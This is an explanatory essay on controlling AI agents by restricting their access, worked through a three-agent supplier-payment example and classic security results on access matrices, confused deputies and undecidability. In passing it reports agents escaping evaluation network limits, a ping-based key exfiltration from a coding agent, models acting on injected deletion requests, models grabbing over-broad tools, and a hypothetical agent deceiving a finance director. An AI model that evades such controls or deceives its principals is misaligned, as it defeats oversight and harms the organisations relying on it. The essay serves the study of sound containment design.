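# Access restriction as a way to control capable AI systems

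## What does it mean to control an AI system by restricting its access?

To control an AI system by restricting its access, the people responsible for it decide which files, networks, accounts, money, machines and computing power it may use. They enforce that decision outside the system, so that the limits do not depend on its cooperation. The method comes from computer security, where engineers developed it after many users began to share a single computer and one user's malice or error could harm the others, as Lampson (1971) observed in *Protection*. Lampson added that the reasons for protection are just as strong for programs as for users. They therefore apply to an AI system, which is a program whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

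A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, gives it a task and lets it choose its next actions. The tools are ordinary programs that search the web, send an email or write to a file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's shorter definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

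A resource is anything an agent can use or affect. Files and machines are resources, and NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide to network security from the US standards institute, also includes services, workflows and network accounts. Another agent is a resource too if it will take on work. A permission is a right to act directly on a resource, such as the right to read a file. An agent's reach is what it can bring about through other agents and programs, which can be much wider than its permissions.

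### How a request becomes an action

Pirch and colleagues trace one request through a typical agent. A user asks it to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The runtime, the conventional program that surrounds the model, sends the model the request, some stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools, all as text. The model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, such as the weather service and a town. The runtime parses that output, runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

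The model in this loop never directly accesses a file or a bank account. It emits text, and another program acts on it. A restriction can be placed between the two, at a component called an enforcement point. This component checks a request against the policy, the rules that separate permitted requests from forbidden ones, and then allows or refuses it. If it allows the request, the resource responds. NIST's *Glossary* divides this work between a decision point, which evaluates the policy, and an enforcement point, which carries out the decision, though for most purposes one name is enough for both.

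*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protection as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor carries. For modern agents, the wall is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. The guard is the enforcement point, and the visitor carries a credential, a secret such as a key or token that proves a right to use a resource.

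The simplest working guard that Saltzer and Schroeder describe is a piece of hardware holding two numbers, a base and a bound, which mark off the stretch of memory a program may use. If the base is 4,000 and the bound is 1,000, the hardware allows a request for address 4,300 and refuses one for address 7,000, whatever the program's instructions are. A program that could change the two numbers would face no limit, so only the supervisor, the program in charge of the machine, may load new values. The hardware enforces this by keeping a separate bit that marks whether the supervisor is running.

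It also has to identify who is asking. In Lampson's idealised system, the machine adds the sender's number to every message, and the sender cannot alter it. If program 6389 sends 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. Agents that work across company networks usually have to show a credential instead, and thieves can steal credentials. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, traces such thefts to keys that organisations protect poorly, share among several agents or never change. The thief then acts under the agent's name, and the logs look normal.

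Access restriction differs from giving the model written instructions. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined come with text files describing how the agent should behave, usually including security advice. Only the model enforces that advice, and later text can override it. A line telling an agent never to pay an unknown supplier is therefore a request. Access restriction would mean having the payment service reject every account that isn't on an approved list.

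### The access matrix

The standard way to write down a policy is still Lampson's table, which has a row for every system that can act and a column for every resource. Each cell lists the permissions that the system has on the resource. If *A*(*s*, *r*) is the set of permissions in the cell for system *s* and resource *r*, the enforcement point allows *s* to perform action *p* on *r* exactly when *p* belongs to *A*(*s*, *r*).

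A company might use three agents to pay its suppliers. An invoice reader opens incoming mail and records what each supplier claims to have delivered and at what price. A payment drafter turns the recorded invoices into draft payments. A payment approver compares the drafts with the records and releases the money. The agents work with four resources: the supplier inbox, the ledger where the company keeps its records, the payment service that moves money, and the permission store that holds the matrix.

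| | Supplier inbox | Ledger | Payment service | Permission store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | read | add entry | none | none |
| Payment drafter | none | read | create draft | none |
| Payment approver | none | read | read draft, release payment | none |

When the drafter asks the payment service to create a draft for €4,200, the enforcement point checks the payment service cell in the drafter's row, finds "create draft" and allows the request. When the drafter asks to release the same payment, the enforcement point refuses, however good the drafter's reasons are, because the cell has no entry for releasing payments.

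Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so engineers seldom store it as a full table. They can store it by row, giving each system unforgeable tokens, called capabilities, for the resources it may use. They can also store it by column, giving each resource an access control list of the systems that may use it. In the example, the payment service's list would name two systems.

No agent has any permission on the permission store. A member of the company's staff edits it and holds authority over access, which is the power to grant, change and revoke permissions. Lampson's matrix also lets systems change permissions. A system with "owner" access to a resource may grant permissions on it, a system whose permission carries a "copy flag" may pass that permission on, and a system with "control" over another may remove that system's permissions. Lampson included the flag because without it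 nobody could stop an untested subordinate program from giving access away. Saltzer and Schroeder show that such rights make it harder to work out who could gain access. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever open a certain file, one has to check whether O'Hara can change the record of who may open it, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that record, and so on.

### Least privilege, refusal by default, and a check on every request

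Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight principles for designing protection. They offered them more as warnings than as strict rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look. Three of the principles matter most in the example.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Anyone with an email address can write to the invoice reader, so it is the agent most exposed to prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. If a forged invoice takes over the reader completely, the attacker can read the rest of the supplier mail and add false entries to the ledger, which may mislead the other two agents. But the attacker cannot order a payment directly, because the reader has no privilege to do so. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe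 a hypothetical firm that gives a single procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in that agent's workflow gains all of the agent's privileges, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

The company in the example also assigns drafting and releasing to separate agents. This follows another of the eight principles, separation of privilege, as does a bank deposit box that needs two keys to open. How much the separation helps depends on whether the two agents fail independently. If both run on the same model, one cleverly worded ledger entry might fool both.

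Least privilege requires someone to know what access the job needs. This is easy enough for three narrow agents, but may not be for an agent with an open-ended task. In a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions at deployment.

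Under refusal by default, an empty cell means no access. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a system should start from no access and list the exceptions, because designers of a large system will always overlook something. If the payment service gains a new function for changing a supplier's bank details, none of the three agents can use it until a person adds the permission. If the policy instead listed only what it forbids, all three could use the function from the first day, perhaps without anyone noticing. A missing permission is also easier to discover than an unneeded one. If the company forgets to give the drafter a permission it needs, invoices pile up and someone investigates. An unneeded permission causes no trouble in ordinary work, so it can stay in place for years.

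Complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for checking every request, means that designers can't save time by storing the result of one check and reusing it. Suppose that at noon, after a strange transfer, the company withdraws the approver's right to release payments. If the payment service checked that right only when the approver started up in the morning, payments will keep going out all afternoon. The 2026 guidance describes the same fault in a customer-support agent, whose stored authorisations let an attacker call sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. Saltzer and Schroeder also apply the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Even if a ledger carefully checks every entry, anyone who can restore an altered backup over it can still tamper with the records.

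### Abilities, motives and users

All three agents in the example could run on the same model, in which case they would have the same abilities and differ only in their rows in the matrix. Restricting access is therefore different from removing abilities, which changes the model itself, for instance by leaving material on malicious software out of its training or by training it further until it can no longer write such software. A model changed in this way is less able wherever anyone runs it. An agent under access restriction keeps all its skills but lacks the means to apply some of them to certain things, so it would still have those skills if it escaped the restriction.

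Alignment is the attempt to make a system's aims and conduct match what its principals, the people it acts for, intend. It shapes what the system tries to do, whereas access restriction limits what happens when it tries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of control methods makes much the same distinction. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, place alignment techniques at the level of the model, and isolation and checks on requests at the level of the surrounding system, where engineers can treat the model as untrusted. They argue for system-level controls because training gives only statistical assurance. A model that has learned never to do something refrains only with some probability, which varies with the input. They give the example of a guard that correctly refuses 99 percent of forbidden requests, which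 leaves 1 percent for attackers to exploit. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred of them would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Looking up a permission in an access matrix has no such error rate, although the person who filled in the matrix may have made mistakes.

Access restriction limits what a model can reach, but in AI policy the word "access" often refers to which people may use a model. A developer might offer a powerful model only to customers whose identity and purpose it has verified. That rule does not restrict the model's own access, since a verified customer can still connect it to every account she owns. Human approval of individual actions is a less clear case. If a payment service will not release money without a person's confirmation, the confirmation is part of the policy and counts as access restriction, whereas merely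 instructing the agent to ask first does not.

### The modest claim and the sufficiency claim

Hardly anyone disputes that restricting access limits damage. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this as the main purpose of least privilege, and they had accidents and errors in mind as well as attacks. The multinational guidance quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* says that lapses in managing an agent's privileges can change the impact of a faulty one "from minor to catastrophic". This is a modest claim, that the same failure does less harm when the same system has fewer permissions, and it leaves open how much harm remains.

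The much stronger sufficiency claim holds that a capable system is under control whenever its access is correctly restricted, whatever its motives. If it is true, a company could rely on its payment drafter even if the drafter had the worst motives, and alignment would be useful but not necessary. The agencies do not go that far. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to treat monitoring and human oversight as essential. This advice would make little sense if correct permissions were enough. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise want to combine system-level restrictions with more robust models, arguing that hardening any one component is rarely enough.

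None of this refutes the sufficiency claim, since cautious advice may only reflect how badly most organisations manage permissions today. Saltzer and Schroeder give a more principled reason to doubt it, which is that security is a negative requirement. To show that a system is secure, one must show that nobody has overlooked any way of breaking it. They thought that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, could produce "false confidence in the system as a whole".

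The claim also depends on what "correctly" means. The drafter has permission to create drafts, so with bad motives it can create fraudulent ones, and every request it makes will pass the check. A defender of the claim can reply that the approver should catch the fraud, or that the drafter's permission was too broad. But if the second reply is always available, "correctly restricted" just means "restricted so that no harm can follow", which makes the claim true by definition and useless to anyone filling in a matrix. The claim has content only if the company can decide beforehand which permissions are correct, without knowing the drafter's motives.

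## Why might restricted access be thought enough?

Nobody has a reliable way to find out what the payment drafter's motives are. A model that wants to pay suppliers honestly and one that behaves honestly only while it expects checks will produce the same drafts for as long as the checks last. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, a 2026 paper, argues that nobody can tell genuine alignment from performed alignment because nobody can see what the most useful parts of a model are doing. Tests of behaviour help less if the model can recognise them. In the newsletter essay *The Alignment Trap*, Vyborov cites a finding that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being under evaluation in 58 percent of test scenarios. A model that notices a test may not behave differently because of it, but its good results are harder to interpret. According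 to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will survive the step beyond human-level systems.

Permissions are much easier to examine. The company can print the drafter's row of the access matrix, then test it by having the drafter request each action it should not be allowed to take. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, another 2026 paper, suggests basing the argument for a system's safety partly on claims such as that it "cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints". An engineer can test that claim by trying to connect. However clever the drafter is, it cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued. If it starts behaving oddly, the company can revoke a permission at once,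 whereas changing the model's motives would mean retraining it.

Tightening permissions also has a more predictable effect than adding safety training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that removing a permission leaves every earlier prohibition in place, provided that enforcement still works and the rules keep their meaning. Training offers no such assurance. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) describe a model trained to reject prompt injections, which rejected over 90 percent of them on a standard benchmark. Researchers then gave it a tool for deleting user accounts, along with retrieved text asking it to "demonstrate" the tool on a particular user. The original model, without this training, refused, but the trained one carried out such deletions 78 percent of the time, apparently because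 it had learned to look for words common in attacks and these requests didn't contain them. This shows that safety training can backfire, but it covers only one kind of training and one kind of attack, so it doesn't show that this usually happens.

Good motives would not prevent every harm. Li and Zhao also report that, even when not under attack, frontier models tend to choose broader tools than their tasks need, and that they kept to least privilege throughout on fewer than 15 percent of requests. Models do this because a narrow tool requires them to specify details such as a folder or an account, while a broad one requires few or none.

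Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make a model's actions safe, because safety depends on what the user has permitted, which isn't in the text the model reads. This seems too strong, since a company can write the drafter's permissions into its instructions, although the model might not follow them.

### How far the advocates go

*Containment Verification*, also from 2026, comes closest to claiming that restricted access is enough. It proposes a layer of software between the model and the world that passes only actions from a defined set, with a formal proof that the layer obeys its specification. "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it", even if it knows exactly how the systems behind the layer work. The guarantee holds only if the agent can affect the world solely through the layer and the running software matches the specification. The permitted actions must also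 be narrow. A drafting agent that can only submit a supplier's name and an amount is easy to contain, but one that can run any command on a computer can bypass most of the guarantee without breaking a rule. The proposal does not cover deception or persuasion.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise treats the model as untrusted and aims to block prohibited actions, whether they result from an attacker, an error or a misaligned objective. It explicitly excludes existential risk. Li and Zhao go further in one respect, suggesting that external checks might let developers remove some of the trained-in defences that make models worse at ordinary tasks. They still accept that some safety properties may belong in the model.

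Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, arrive at access restriction by elimination. Their *Loss of Control Playbook* covers events ranging from hard-to-contain damage on a national scale to human extinction. They would ideally intervene on what AI systems are able and inclined to do. But researchers do not agree on which abilities and inclinations could lead to loss of control, what those abilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous, so policymakers who want to act now need another approach.

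The *Playbook* therefore proposes three points of intervention outside the model: the deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the combination of a task and a setting. Scanning archive documents for an army carries much less risk than helping it select targets. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and permissions determine how it may use them. For example, a system might be connected to a social media site with permission to read posts but not to publish any. Stix and colleagues recommend that, for each affordance, the deployer ask whether the task needs it, consider every action it could make possible, and then cut the permissions to the minimum. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

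Limits on access also apply to pure malfunction, in which a system fails without being misaligned. GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI, explained the word "distribute" when asked about one very rare string of characters. Even an agent with excellent motives could make an equally strange mistake while handling money, and a limit on payments would still apply.

But Stix and colleagues call their framework complementary, and they expect it to weaken because restrictions make systems less useful, so competition will push companies and governments to relax them. More advanced systems may also persuade people to grant more access or find ways round the limits. They predict an eventual "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. For that stage they recommend adding testing, monitoring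 and emergency plans. The *Playbook* therefore supports restricting access today much better than it supports relying on restrictions indefinitely.

Vyborov calls control over tools "the actual safety lever". He argues that someone who wants to build a nuclear weapon is harmless without enriched uranium, and that companies that synthesise DNA already screen orders for sequences from known pathogens. He would put the strictest controls on power grids, water systems, core financial networks and automated nuclear and biological laboratories, with hospital and telecommunications systems in a second tier. The uranium comparison is weakest for his third tier, which includes automated hacking and mass deception by phone and email, because much of what those need is software that people can copy. Vyborov says the chance to control it may already be slipping away. He still considers alignment necessary.

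Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has similarly mixed views. LatestLY, a news site, reported in January 2026 that he wanted the industry to prioritise containment before full alignment. But his Microsoft AI essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, calls for both containment and alignment to continue indefinitely.

### Five conditions

None of these writers defends the sufficiency claim in full, but their arguments suggest what would have to be true for it to hold:

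1. Every serious harm needs a resource that people can withhold.
2. People can set a bound in advance on what a set of permissions allows.
3. Enforcement holds against the system, even if the system tries to defeat it.
4. The access that remains is enough for useful work.
5. Those who grant access do so well, and for every system that matters.

Call the set of permissions *P*, the system's reach *R*(*P*), and the set of serious harms *H*. By the first condition, some choice of *P* puts every serious harm out of reach, since people can withhold something that each harm needs. The second gives them a bound, *B*(*P*), which contains everything in *R*(*P*) and perhaps more. If *B*(*P*) contains no serious harm, they know that *R*(*P*) doesn't either. By the fourth, at least one *P* that passes this test still lets the system do its job, and by the fifth, people choose such a *P* for every system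 that matters. The third ensures that whatever a system then does stays within *R*(*P*). So:

outcome ∈ *R*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*P*), and *B*(*P*) ∩ *H* = ∅.

The outcome therefore cannot be a serious harm, whatever the drafter's motives. An honest drafter and a malicious one would choose different outcomes, but neither could choose a seriously harmful one. This is the limiting case that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes. The derivation also defines "correctly restricted" permissions as those for which *B*(*P*) contains no serious harm. This definition isn't circular, and the company can check whether permissions meet it without knowing anything about the drafter's motives.

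Suppose the payment service pays only approved suppliers, releases at most €5,000 a day, and stops each week until an employee checks the bank statement. The agents can then misdirect at most €35,000 between checks. If the company counts only losses above €50,000 as serious, and theft is the only harm it fears, it can let all three agents work without trusting any of them.

Now suppose the drafter also writes a weekly note to the finance director. In one note, it falsely tells her that a supplier will stop deliveries unless the company prepays €200,000, and she makes the transfer herself. The drafter has done serious harm without using any permission on the payment service, so the first condition appears to fail. A defender could reply that the drafter needed a channel to the director, which the company could have withheld. But almost every useful agent has to communicate with someone. Defining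 resources more broadly, to include such channels, therefore makes the first condition easier to meet but the fourth harder.

The daily cap made it easy to calculate a bound, but the original matrix, which has no cap, is harder to read. The invoice reader has no permission on the payment service, so its row looks harmless. But if it enters a false €80,000 invoice in the ledger, the drafter will turn the entry into a draft, and the approver will check the draft against that same entry, find that they match and release the money. The drafter and the approver will both have done what the company wanted. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, a 2026 paper, examines how the permissions of several agents can combine in this way.

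Even a single permission can allow more than it appears to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which could run the `ping` command without human approval. The command tests whether another machine is reachable, but first it looks up that machine's name on the network. An attacker could get the agent to put secret keys into the name, and the lookup would then send them to the attacker. Without the second condition, a company's permissions might still be safe, but the company couldn't know that they were.

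Even with a perfect matrix, the money can still be sent if enforcement fails. For example, the drafter might find a bug that makes the payment service release any draft whose description contains a certain phrase. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents got around the network limits on an internal evaluation by sending requests through a shared service for software packages, and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the incident to lapses in established principles, including complete mediation, and denies that it shows containment is inherently ineffective. That is a fair answer to the claim that containment can never work, but it doesn't show that engineers can find every such lapse before a capable agent does.

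Safety doesn't depend directly on the fourth condition, as it does on the others. An agent with no permissions can't pay anyone, but it also does no work. Suppose the €5,000 cap blocks an urgent €12,000 repair bill, and then another. Sooner or later a manager will raise the cap, perhaps high enough that the weekly loss could be serious. Restrictions that block useful work are therefore likely to lead to bad decisions about access, and Stix and colleagues expect much the same on a larger scale.

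People also make bad decisions about access when they are under no pressure. A manager might let the drafter release payments while a colleague is on holiday, then forget to withdraw the permission. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a phone app has a developer who can decide what access it needs, whereas an agent may have only a user who describes a task in ordinary language and knows nothing about security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which makes least privilege its first principle for agents, divides the work among developers, deployers and cloud platforms. This gives more of the work to people with the right expertise, but makes each depend on the others.

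Finally, the company controls only its own agents. Its matrix has no row for a criminal's agent that breaks into the payment service, so good decisions about the drafter don't restrict that agent. Suleyman extends the point to superintelligence, which he thinks every laboratory, start-up and government would have to keep contained and aligned permanently. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to this.

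## Can a system's reach be worked out from its permissions?

The second condition requires that, before switching its agents on, the company knows the limits of what they could bring about. It can read their permissions from the access matrix, but their reach also depends on what other agents and programs do with what they receive. It is hard to find a bound on their reach that is both reliable and tight enough to exclude serious harm.

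### Permission and reach

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain the difference between permission and reach with two programs named Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file of user accounts and to send messages to Bob, who has no permission on the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob can read it anyway, and neither program has broken a rule. Bob's reach, which Miller and Shapiro call "authority", therefore depends on both how the permissions are arranged and how Alice behaves. They add that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean either least permission or least reach, and that the two are enormously different.

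Nobody can predict in general how every program will behave, so Miller and Shapiro use a conservative bound, for which the result is either "no" or "maybe". A "no" is reliable because it means that no chain of permissions exists along which the effect could travel, while a "maybe" means only that such a chain exists. The simplest bound depends only on the arrangement of permissions and assumes that every program is hostile. This suits the sufficiency claim, which is supposed to hold whatever the agents' motives.

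We can calculate this bound for the three payment agents by drawing an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first can change something the second reads.

| | Can change | Can read | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | ledger | supplier inbox | drafter, approver |
| Payment drafter | drafts in the payment service | ledger | approver |
| Payment approver | payments | ledger, drafts | none |

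The reader's bound then builds up in four steps:

1. The reader can add ledger entries, because it has permission to.
2. The drafter reads the ledger, so the reader may influence which drafts the drafter creates.
3. The approver reads both the ledger and the drafts, so the reader may influence which payments the approver releases.
4. The approver changes nothing that another agent reads, so the calculation stops.

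In symbols, let *A*(*t*) be the permissions in agent *t*'s row, and let *s* ⇝ *t* mean that *t* is *s* itself or that a chain of arrows leads from *s* to *t*. Then:

*B*(*s*) = ⋃ { *A*(*t*) : *s* ⇝ *t* }

The reader's row contains only one action that changes anything, but its bound contains three, including releasing payments. The drafter's bound contains two such actions, and the approver's contains one. None of the three agents can edit the matrix in the permission store, even if they all conspire.

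The result also depends on who or what is included. Strangers can email the supplier inbox, so a row for them would have an arrow to the reader, and their bound would also include releasing payments. The finance director reads the drafter's weekly notes, so a row for her would extend the drafter's bound to include everything she can do.

A "maybe" for payments is correct but not very helpful. The company wants the reader to influence payments, since that is the purpose of recording invoices. But judging from the arrangement alone, the reader might cause a payment of any size to anyone.

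A tighter bound has to take into account the behaviour of at least one program. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with the "caretaker", a few lines of code that one program, Alice, places between two others, Bob and Carol. The caretaker forwards Bob's messages to Carol until Alice tells it to stop. Listing only the programs with permission on Carol leaves out Bob, who can use Carol through the caretaker. Treating every program as hostile overestimates Bob's reach, because it allows for the caretaker giving him direct access to Carol, which its code never does. Miller and Shapiro advise judging possible adversaries by the arrangement of permissions alone, and relying on a program's behaviour only where there is reason to be confident of it.

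The €5,000 daily cap tightens the reader's bound in the same way. To rely on it, the company has to understand the small program that enforces the cap and the list of approved suppliers, but not the drafter or the approver. The company can therefore meet the second condition for money by putting a simple program at the only point where money can leave, whereas studying the agents more closely would not have given it a figure.

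### The confused deputy

How a program finds out which resource to use also affects its reach. Miller and Shapiro compare two commands that copy a file on Unix operating systems. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's command shell passes the program `cp` two file names. `cp` must open the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name, which means all of the user's files. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files first and passes them to `cat` already open. In practice `cat` also runs with all the user's permissions, but it would still work if the system limited its access to those two open files.

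*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers gave its compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, permission to write to the system directory so that it could record statistics in a file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

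Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held permissions from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which it was using for each file. He considers the obvious fixes and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in the system directory, but some users might have legitimate access to files in it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two sets of permissions, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

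The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. To foresee this, Hardy says, an engineer would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Anyone trying to bound a system's reach faces the same problem, because one extra entry in the compiler's row extended the reach of every user who could run it.

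Hardy's remedy is the capability, which both identifies a file and permits its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and he didn't have one. A set of university lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, gives a Unix solution in which a separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes it to the compiler, as in the `cat` method. Whether a system stores its access matrix by row or by column therefore makes a practical difference. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access control lists require names for resources that are separate from the permissions to use them, and that confused deputies arise from this separation. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capability systems and access control lists are fundamentally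 different.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a software security company, predicts that AI agents will lead to more confused deputies and recommends capabilities for them too. Capabilities would help with an agent that opens whatever file an email names, but they help less with the payment approver. If the reader had to supply a capability for every payment it gives rise to, the false €80,000 invoice would fail because the reader has no such capabilities, but every honest invoice would fail too. The company needs the reader to trigger payments that the reader can't make itself, and a fraudulent entry differs from a proper one only in being false.

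### Can a permission leak?

The payment agents' matrix never changes while they work, but in most systems the matrix does change, because owners share files and programs start other programs. Miller and colleagues argue that a description of any security mechanism is incomplete without the rules for changing permissions.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) whether one can tell from such rules who might eventually gain a permission. In their model, the rules are a finite set of commands. Each command checks whether certain permissions are in certain cells of the matrix and, if they are, makes a fixed list of changes, each of which adds or deletes a permission or creates or destroys a row or column. A typical command lets a file's owner give another user permission to read it. A command leaks a permission if it adds that permission to a cell that did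 not contain it, and a matrix is safe for that permission if no sequence of commands, however long, ends in a leak.

Leaks are often harmless. Sharing a file, for example, counts as a leak. To find out whether an untrusted system could ever gain permission to release payments, one first removes from the matrix everyone who could grant that permission but can be trusted not to, then checks whether the remaining matrix is safe.

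Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. They did so by building a computer out of an access matrix. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to fixed rules. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop. The construction goes as follows:

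- Each square of the tape becomes a row in the matrix, and "own" permissions link each row to the next.
- The symbol on a square becomes a permission that the row holds on itself.
- One more permission marks which square the machine is reading and what state the machine is in.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command. Take the rule "in state *q*, on reading X, write Y, move left and enter state *p*". The matching command finds the row that holds *q* and X, deletes both, adds Y there and adds *p* to the row on its left.
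- If the machine moves past the last square it has used, a command creates a new row.

The permission that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Devising a separate algorithm for each set of rules would not help either. Some Turing machines can imitate all the others, and the commands built from such a machine are a fixed set of rules for which no algorithm always works.

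Harrison and colleagues' result proves only that designers can write rules under which nobody can work out who might gain a permission. Miller and Shapiro call writing such rules "depressingly easy", but they say people often misread the result as proof that nobody can ever work this out, whatever the rules. Harrison and colleagues also said that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would just have to work on individual systems or restricted kinds of system.

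Harrison and colleagues identified two restricted kinds of system for which an algorithm can determine whether a permission can leak. In the first, every command makes only one change. The shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak then has a limited length, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. But even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two changes, and Harrison and colleagues thought such systems unrealistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the original analysis of how hard this case is and supplied a corrected proof.

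In the second kind, no command can create anything, so the matrix can take only a finite number of forms, though that number is usually enormous. The payment agents' matrix has twelve cells, and if each could hold any combination of five permissions, it would have 2⁶⁰ possible forms, about a billion billion. Harrison and colleagues showed that this case probably takes exponential time to decide. Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle but does not make it practical to answer.

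The take-grant model is much more manageable. Every system and resource is a point, every permission is an arrow, and two special permissions, "take" and "grant", allow other permissions to be passed on. If the drafter has "take" on the approver, the drafter can take any permission the approver holds. If the approver has "grant" on the drafter, the approver can give the drafter any permission it holds. Systems can also create new systems and give up permissions. When every point is a system that can act, the drafter can obtain the permission to release payments exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows connects it to a system that already has that permission.

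The direction of the arrows doesn't matter. Suppose the drafter has only "grant" on the approver, so it can give the approver permissions but can't take any from it directly. To get the approver's permission to release payments, the drafter creates a new program, on which it has both special permissions, and gives the approver "grant" on that program. The approver then gives the program its permission to release payments, and the drafter takes that permission from the program. This works only if the approver cooperates, but the test assumes that it might.

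A simple search can find a chain of arrows. Bishop's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system of this kind in 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof, and that the time needed to decide whether it is secure grows in proportion to its size. Designers can therefore choose rules that make it easy to work out where permissions could spread.

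The company chose even simpler rules, under which its agents can't change any permission. No permission can leak to an agent, so the matrix is safe in Harrison and colleagues' sense. Yet the reader agent can still cause an €80,000 payment, because safety in this sense concerns only who may gain a permission, and the reader agent acts through permissions that other agents already have. The company's analysis also leaves out the employee who edits the permission store, on the grounds that she is trustworthy. If an agent can persuade her to change an entry, the matrix is less safe than the calculation suggested.

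### Does a guard have to predict harm?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar proof to argue that nobody could contain an AI system far more intelligent than people. Suppose an algorithm could always determine whether running a given program on a given input would harm humans. For any Turing machine, we can write a program that runs the machine in isolation and then, if it stops, does something harmful. This program harms people exactly when the machine stops, so the algorithm could also determine whether any given machine stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can do.

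The proof is sound, but its conclusion about containment depends on an unusual definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise allows it to act. Refusal by default doesn't try to allow every harmless action. A payment service that rejects every account outside an approved list makes no prediction about the drafter. It needs only a conservative bound that gives a reliable "no", but it will block some harmless payments, perhaps many.

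Harrison and colleagues had hoped for a one-sided test of this sort, similar to a well-known test for the grammars of programming languages. A grammar that passes that test is certainly unambiguous, while one that fails may or may not be, and most programming languages have grammars that pass. The researchers thought an equally useful test for permissions would be very difficult to find. A test that most useful systems fail would be safe to rely on, but it would be of little help to a company that needs such systems for its work.

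The proof also assumes that the program can call an operation that harms people. If the enforcement point refuses that operation, the program can finish its calculation without doing harm. The first condition covers whether people can withhold every harmful operation, which computability theory doesn't settle. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss sealing a superintelligence off completely, but object that this would mean giving up its benefits.

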